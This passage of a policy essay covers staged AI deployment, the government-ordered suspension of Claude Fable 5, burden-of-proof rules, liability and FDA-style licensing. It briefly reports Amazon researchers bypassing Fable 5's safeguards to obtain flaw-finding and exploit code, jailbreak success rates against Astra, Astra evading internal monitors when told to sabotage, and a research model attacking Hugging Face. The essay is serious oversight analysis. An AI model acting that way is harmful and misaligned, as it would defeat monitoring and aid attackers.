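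The limits on functions lasted longer. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general version would review code and repair flaws but refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code showing that an attack on a flaw works. OpenAI at first reserved more advanced work for a small group of testers. In November it offered GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research, to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI said this model had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The flaws have since been repaired, so ordinary users benefited indirectly, as they did with Mythos Preview.

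The boundary between permitted and forbidden functions is not secure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still succeeded, although OpenAI has safeguards beyond the model's refusals. The system card also warns that a user could combine harmless-looking steps from several accounts into an attack. Repair and attack also overlap, because both require finding a flaw first.

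Monitoring has limits too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI has not shown that the model would do this without those instructions, but the result weakens the assumption that a developer will notice every serious failure.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 centred on the overlap between repair and attack. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

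The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

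Anthropic argued that the marginal risk was negligible. It found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It also objected that if the government applied the same standard to every company, recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop almost all new releases. These claims come from the company itself, which had an obvious interest in making the problem look small.

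The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also causes more harmless programming requests to be blocked than before.

The case shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, even after a very large release. But the withdrawal can be crude when the developer knows little about its users. Here, Americans lost access because of an order about foreigners. The immediate loss was probably modest for most customers. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* said that programmers could still use Anthropic's other models, but that Vercel did not know whether Fable 5 would return.

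If Anthropic was right about the risk, the suspension was a false refusal. But the release led to a stronger safeguard, even though testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the old ones before launch.

### When people can learn from deployment

Gradual deployment works well when harm appears early, somebody notices it, the damage stays small and the developer can undo the release. The flattering version of GPT-4o met these conditions reasonably well.

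Short release stages miss social effects that take years to appear. Suppose pupils who use an AI tutor get better marks this year but write worse five years later. A four-week stage would show only the improvement. By the time the harm became clear, nearly every school might be using such a tutor, leaving no similar pupils for comparison. A developer could preserve a comparison for a while by giving schools access in random order, but some schools would have to wait years.

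Some harms stay hidden even when they happen quickly. A person whose loan application fails because of a biased model sees only a rejection letter. The developer would have to compare decisions across many applicants to find this harm, because complaints alone might never reveal it.

A staged rollout requires that damage stay small, and a single catastrophic failure would violate that requirement. If each failure in the rollout above started an epidemic instead of harming one user, the second stage alone would have about a 39% chance of starting at least one epidemic. For dangers like this, the evidence has to come from tests, barriers or safer versions of the task.

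Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them. Hosting the model for several months first will reveal many ordinary faults, but it will reveal less about what people can do after they remove the safeguards. OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 before the full model, an approach that limits how much is released at each step, though no step can be undone.

Dependence can make even a hosted model hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users were so attached to the old model that the company restored it for paying customers within days. After the Fable 5 order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider how they would keep operating if they lost a model. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to do a job cannot quickly go back to the old method. Developers can make withdrawal less disruptive by asking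 early customers to keep an alternative working, though customers then pay for both.

The developer must also be willing to stop. Tewari cites a warning from research on investment that a series of steps preserves a real choice only if the possible loss is bounded and the investor still has a meaningful decision to make later. A company's trial with selected customers is mostly a formality if it has already promised investors a general release next week.

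### The people who go first

Early users bear risks on behalf of everyone who waits, much as patients abroad did with thalidomide. Some choose to, such as a security company that applies to Daybreak knowing that the tool is new and imperfect, and they get the benefits first. An ordinary customer may not realise that an update is still on trial, and bystanders have not consented to what van de Poel would call an experiment on them.

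Developers can reply that an immediate general release would expose far more people, also without their consent. This is a good argument for starting small, but it does not settle who should go first. A company might choose a poor country because its regulators are weak, then sell the improved product elsewhere. The arrangement would be fairer if companies asked for volunteers, told them about known faults and compensated anyone harmed, though only compensation would help bystanders.

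### Drugs approved on condition

Medicine has a long record of releasing products before the evidence is complete. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to give "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious disease if the drug has an early effect, such as shrinking a tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. The FDA introduced the scheme during the AIDS epidemic, when many patients were dying before ordinary trials could finish.

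Companies have often been slow to complete the trials meant to confirm a drug's benefit after accelerated approval. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals, of which 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of those, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, in a few cases by more than five years. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid had spent over $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials.

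Confirmatory trials have not always supported the decision to approve a drug early. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. They reported in 2024 that confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20, although the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. It can also take years to withdraw a drug that fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, in 2011. A large trial showed in 2019 that it did not work, but it stayed on the market until 2023.

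Incentives explain much of this. A company already selling a drug has little to gain from a trial that might end those sales, and patients may refuse to risk receiving a placebo when a doctor can prescribe the drug. In 2022, Congress let the FDA require companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval and made it easier for the agency to withdraw approval. The European Union's conditional approvals last one year, so companies must apply each year to renew them.

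An AI developer has the same reason to lose interest in a study once customers are paying. A regulator or a company's board could copy the European rule by capping a release at, say, 100,000 users until the developer produces the promised results. The studies would have to be much faster than drug trials to keep up with new models.

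## Who must prove what, and who decides?

Assessments of frontier models often end without a clear answer, and the decision whether to release the model then depends on the rule for undecided cases. Under one rule, the developer may deploy only after showing that the model is acceptably safe. Under another, the developer may deploy unless a regulator shows that the model is dangerous. Under a third, the developer may deploy without permission but must pay for any harm.

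Suppose developers finish 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. Assessment identifies three of the dangerous models and proves that 20 of the safe ones are safe. That leaves 77 models undecided, seven of them dangerous. Suppose a developer earns 5 from each release, and each dangerous model would cause harm of 100.

| Rule | Safe models released (of 90) | Dangerous models released (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
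| Developer must show safety | 20 | 0 |
| Regulator must show danger | 90 | 7 |
| Developer pays for all harm | 20 | 0 |
| Developer pays, but has only 40 | 90 | 7 |

The tests are equally good in every row. A developer that pays for all harm withholds an undecided model, because a 9% chance of owing 100 has an expected cost of 9, more than the 5 it would earn. If the developer has only 40 to lose, the expected cost falls to 3.6, so it releases the model.

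The first rule prevents seven more dangerous releases than the second, but it also blocks 70 more safe ones. It is therefore better only if a dangerous release does more than ten times as much harm as a safe one does good.

The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. Requiring the developer to prove safety could amount to a ban if that meant ruling out very rare failures by testing alone, while requiring the regulator to prove harm would let everything through if the regulator had to show that a disaster was certain.

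The burden of proof also affects how much evidence is produced. A developer that must show safety has a reason to pay for better tests, but if the regulator must show danger, the developer may prefer not to look for it. American chemicals law put the burden on the regulator for 40 years. Under a 1976 act, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, and could go ahead if the agency did nothing. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15% of these notices included any health or safety test data. The EPA could order tests, but first it needed evidence that the chemical might be harmful or that people would be widely exposed to it.

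Congress reversed the default in 2016, and a company must now wait for the EPA's decision. The agency met the 90-day limit in fewer than a tenth of its reviews between 2017 and 2022, according to the same office.

### The case for precaution

The precautionary principle is the usual argument for making developers prove that a technology is safe, but not every version of it requires this. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This lets a government act on incomplete evidence but does not settle who must prove what. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

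The principle is most convincing when the harm would be irreversible and would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. A developer can release a wrongly withheld model later, but it cannot recall published weights. Someone who wants to store explosives beside a school should have to show that the store is safe, rather than leave the parents to show that it will blow up. The owner makes the profit, chose the site and knows what is in the boxes. A frontier developer is in much the same position towards bystanders.

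The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version gives no guidance, because precautions create risks too. For a model that finds software flaws, the principle forbids both releasing it, which could help attackers, and withholding it, which could leave defenders exposed. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice new and vivid risks more than familiar ones, and mind losses more than missed gains.

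Some defenders of the principle reply by restricting it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner recommends choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the cautious option, and believe the other options could lead to outcomes they could not accept. Those feared outcomes must also be realistic. Sunstein himself accepts a version limited to catastrophes, provided that governments also consider what the precautions cost.

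On this version, a flattering chatbot would not qualify for special precaution, but a model that might help someone start an epidemic could. Gardiner's condition about gains is harder to satisfy. Bostrom's dying patients care a great deal about what they would gain from superintelligence, so the restricted principle would not require them to wait. It also gives no guidance when both options risk catastrophe, for instance when the model that could help start an epidemic is also the best hope of stopping one.

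Judging whether a feared catastrophe is realistic also requires assessment. One solution is to shift the burden of proof to the developer once the regulator has shown a credible route to very serious harm, such as a model's success on AISI's hardened network. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Developers of ordinary office software would have nothing to prove, and the regulator would not have to predict a particular attack. This approach would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

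### Making developers pay afterwards

The economist Steven Shavell compared prior regulation with liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Both can make a company take care. Regulation tells it what to do beforehand, while liability leaves the choice to the company and charges it for the harm. He identifies four considerations:

1. If the company knows more than the regulator about the risk and the ways to reduce it, liability is better, because it leaves the decision to the company.
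2. If the harm could exceed what the company is able to pay, regulation is better, because the company will ignore the part it cannot pay.
3. If victims are unlikely to sue successfully, regulation is again better. They may not know who harmed them, or the harm may be spread thinly over many people or take years to appear.
4. Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts deal only with harm that has happened, whereas a regulator has to supervise everybody.

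Liability should therefore work fairly well when an AI agent deletes a customer's database. The customer knows what happened and which product did it, the developer can afford the damages, and the developer is better able than any official to prevent a repeat. Liability works badly when a criminal uses a model to write an attack, because the victim may never learn which model the criminal used, or whether the criminal used one.

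The strongest reason for regulating before deployment is that a company may cause losses too large for it to pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a safeguard costing $2 billion would remove the risk. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to society. But if the company can pay at most $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $500 million, so it saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

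Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable without limit for accidents, but this did not lead TEPCO to build a high enough sea wall at Fukushima. After the accident there in 2011, TEPCO could not meet the cost alone, and the state took control of the company the following year. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion.

Compulsory insurance raises the amount a company can pay, but no insurer would cover a trillion dollars. As another remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after a smaller accident if it showed that the developer had risked a much larger one. Developers would then have a reason to worry about catastrophes before any happened. The proposal depends on smaller accidents revealing the risk first, and an engineered virus might cause a catastrophe without any earlier accident.

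The burden of proof matters in court too. A new EU directive on product liability applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. A victim must show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. The maker then has to disprove it. This helps with Shavell's third consideration but not with his second.

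Shavell concludes that neither safety regulation nor liability is generally sufficient alone. Most countries use both for cars, which must meet safety rules before sale and whose makers must still pay for defects.

### What an FDA for AI could copy

Drug approval is the best-known system in which the developer must show that a product is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examines whether this approach would suit foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature. It concentrates on how the FDA regulates Class III medical devices, the riskiest category, which includes pacemakers. It judges foundation models to be at least as complex as these devices, more novel, and potentially just as dangerous.

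Besides approving or rejecting a finished product, the FDA agrees the test plan with the company in advance, can inspect the company's data and systems at will, and collects reports of harm after the product goes on sale. The company also has to pass several gates, the first before it tests anything on people. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends a similar gate before a foundation model goes on the market. It also recommends compulsory outside audits and notifying regulators before large training runs.

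Approval before sale gives a regulator most of its power. *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation*, a memo by the American research group AI Now Institute on a discussion among experts on medicine and AI, explains that a drug company has most reason to cooperate while it is waiting for permission to sell, and that the FDA's influence drops considerably afterwards. The memo also credits the agency with making companies produce knowledge that would otherwise not exist. AI regulators could do the same, even if they never refused a model, by requiring developers to do specified studies and hand over the results.

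Other parts of the drug approval system transfer badly to AI. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the fit in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as granting a licence only after a minimum of experiments. A pill is the same in every pharmacy, but an AI developer can change a model weekly, and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools, so it is unclear which product the licence would cover. Several companies may share responsibility for the final system. Some harms are too poorly understood to estimate their probability, and some can spread from one system or person to others, whereas a drug's side effects mostly affect only the patient. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI, but they think simpler rules and better tests could come first and give regulators the knowledge that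 licensing would require.

Effectiveness is also hard to judge. The FDA accepts serious side effects in a cancer drug because it can weigh them against longer survival. Nobody can name the one benefit that should be weighed against the risks of GPT-6.2 Astra. The AI Now Institute still wants regulators to demand evidence of benefits, because without it they have nothing to weigh against the harms.

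The two institutes differ on where to require approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants it for the model itself, where a single fault can spread to thousands of products, and again for high-risk uses. The experts who met at the AI Now Institute thought the FDA's approach worked best for finished applications, since listing every possible harm from a base model may be impossible. The better choice probably depends on the danger. Evaluators can test a model directly for the ability to break into networks, because a model with that ability has it wherever people use it. But whether a model gives good advice about chest pain depends on the clinic, the patients and the software around it.

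Requiring approval only before sale would also miss internal use. OpenAI's research model IM1, which was never for sale, attacked Hugging Face. A closer parallel is the FDA's earlier requirement for permission before the first human trial. An AI version would require permission before a developer gave a highly capable model access to the internet or to the developer's own research systems.

Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that AI models produce speech, so requiring a licence to release one could be a "prior restraint", which the American constitution rarely allows. Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to AI models. The argument seems stronger against a rule on what a chatbot may say about politics than against a test of whether an agent can take over a power company's computers.

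### The American federal rules

President Trump's administration considered an approval process for AI similar to the one for drugs, then ruled it out. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI". A draft in May let developers give the government access to their models for up to 90 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

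*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to some AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then provide access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners". Public release may come much later. The order states that it authorises no compulsory licence or preclearance. Developers do not have to show that their models are safe, and the order gives the government no power to stop a release if it finds a danger or runs out of time.

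Outsiders know little about how the arrangement works. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the voluntary framework in August but not published it. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

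The government has also stopped a release without any licensing law. Ten days after the order, it used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of those laws directly against AI models. Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on the release of future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

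In practice, Anthropic had to satisfy the government before it could restore the models, and there was no published standard or deadline. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with officials, and its chief executive complained about the government picking customers. A formal licence might burden developers less, because they would know in advance what they had to prove.

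The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory. MeriTalk reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, with details of its training and safety tests, before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model, but they could deploy it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

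The bill therefore makes the developer responsible for handing over evidence and the government responsible for reaching a conclusion. Sixty days is plenty of time to test a model on an existing cyber range, but too short to build a new one like Zero Energy or to run a laboratory trial with novices. If only those slower methods could reveal a danger, the model would go on sale before anyone found it.

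The FDA worked under a similar deadline when it received the application for thalidomide. Frances Kelsey extended the deadline by ruling the application incomplete each time the company resubmitted it, which restarted the clock. A rule that paused the deadline while the NSA waited for required information from a developer would openly give reviewers the same extra time.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. It is before two House committees, and it lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Other proposals choose different rules:

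- The AI Kill Switch Act, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model that it considers too dangerous. The government would have to act first.
- The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million a day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) defines acceptable risk reduction partly by reference to a model's anticipated benefits, so somebody would have to estimate those too.

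### Europe, the states and China

The EU's AI Act does not require general-purpose models to be approved before release. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Most leading developers have also signed a code of practice that commits them to send the European Commission a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable.

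The developer can release the model without waiting for the Commission to agree. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, demand changes if it has a serious and substantiated concern, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer thus has to make a case for safety, but the Commission has to find any faults in it, usually after release, which may be too late if the model's weights are open.

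California came close to a stricter rule in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure instead. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which few other laws cover. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework, so a company could lower its risk of a penalty by promising less.

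New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed also banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments replaced the ban with duties close to California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that Illinois lawmakers had recently passed a frontier safety bill too. The Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development for three years.

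China already requires something close to a licence. Companies must register a public chatbot with the authorities before launch, after a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard calls for the model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. Much of this testing concerns political content. A refusal rate is easy to measure, but it would reveal little about whether an agent stays within its permissions.

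| Rule | Who must show what | If the assessment is unfinished or inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Nobody has to show anything | The developer can release |
| US export controls, as used in June | The developer must satisfy officials | The model stays blocked |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | The developer provides evidence, and the NSA recommends changes | The developer can release if the NSA misses its deadline |
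| EU AI Act | The developer assesses the risk, and the Commission must justify intervening | The developer can release, and the Commission can act later |
| California and New York | The developer discloses its own assessment | The developer can release |
| Chinese registration | The developer must pass the required tests | The service stays off the market |

### Whether the assessors are up to it

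When a review has a deadline, the assessor's budget affects how strict the rule is. Suppose developers submit 30 models a year and the assessor can review only ten. If unreviewed models can go on sale when the deadline passes, 20 a year will do so. If they must wait, the queue grows by 20 a year. Cutting the assessor's budget would therefore loosen a rule of the first kind, such as the American AI Security Act, but tighten one of the second kind, like the FDA's.

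The American centre, CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to Associated Press. That $10 million would pay for almost 60,000 of GPT-6.2 Astra's median runs on Zero Energy, so the budget matters more for designing new tests than for repeating old ones. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act, even when they book a flight. Checking only that an agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

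Regulators of other dangerous technologies are much larger. Britain's aviation regulator has £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and its nuclear regulator has about £90 million and 700 staff, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the American centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

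CAISI has expertise. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations, and that five leading developers had agreed to give it access to their models, in some cases to versions with weaker safeguards. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the developers nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to act on its findings.

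Its leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre had not resumed publication by November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear politicians could soften or suppress the findings, while others hope the link will bring the centre more influence and money.

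AISI has more money and continues to publish, so outsiders can check its reasoning. In December it published its Zero Energy results, including the network's faults. But it belongs to a government department that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Developers also give it access voluntarily, so one that was unhappy with its reports could stop sending it models.

Giving the work to the NSA would solve some of these problems. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, and the NSA knows more than most about how real attackers operate. But it works mostly in secret, so the public might learn only that a model had passed. Its reviews under the bill would also leave out discrimination, bad medical advice and most other everyday harms.

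Charging developers for reviews could provide steadier funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute supports compulsory fees as a way to protect a regulator's independence. But the AI Now Institute warns that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay its fees, which gives them leverage over the agency. Congress could reduce that leverage by setting the fee by law, so that developers pay the same whether or not they like the results.
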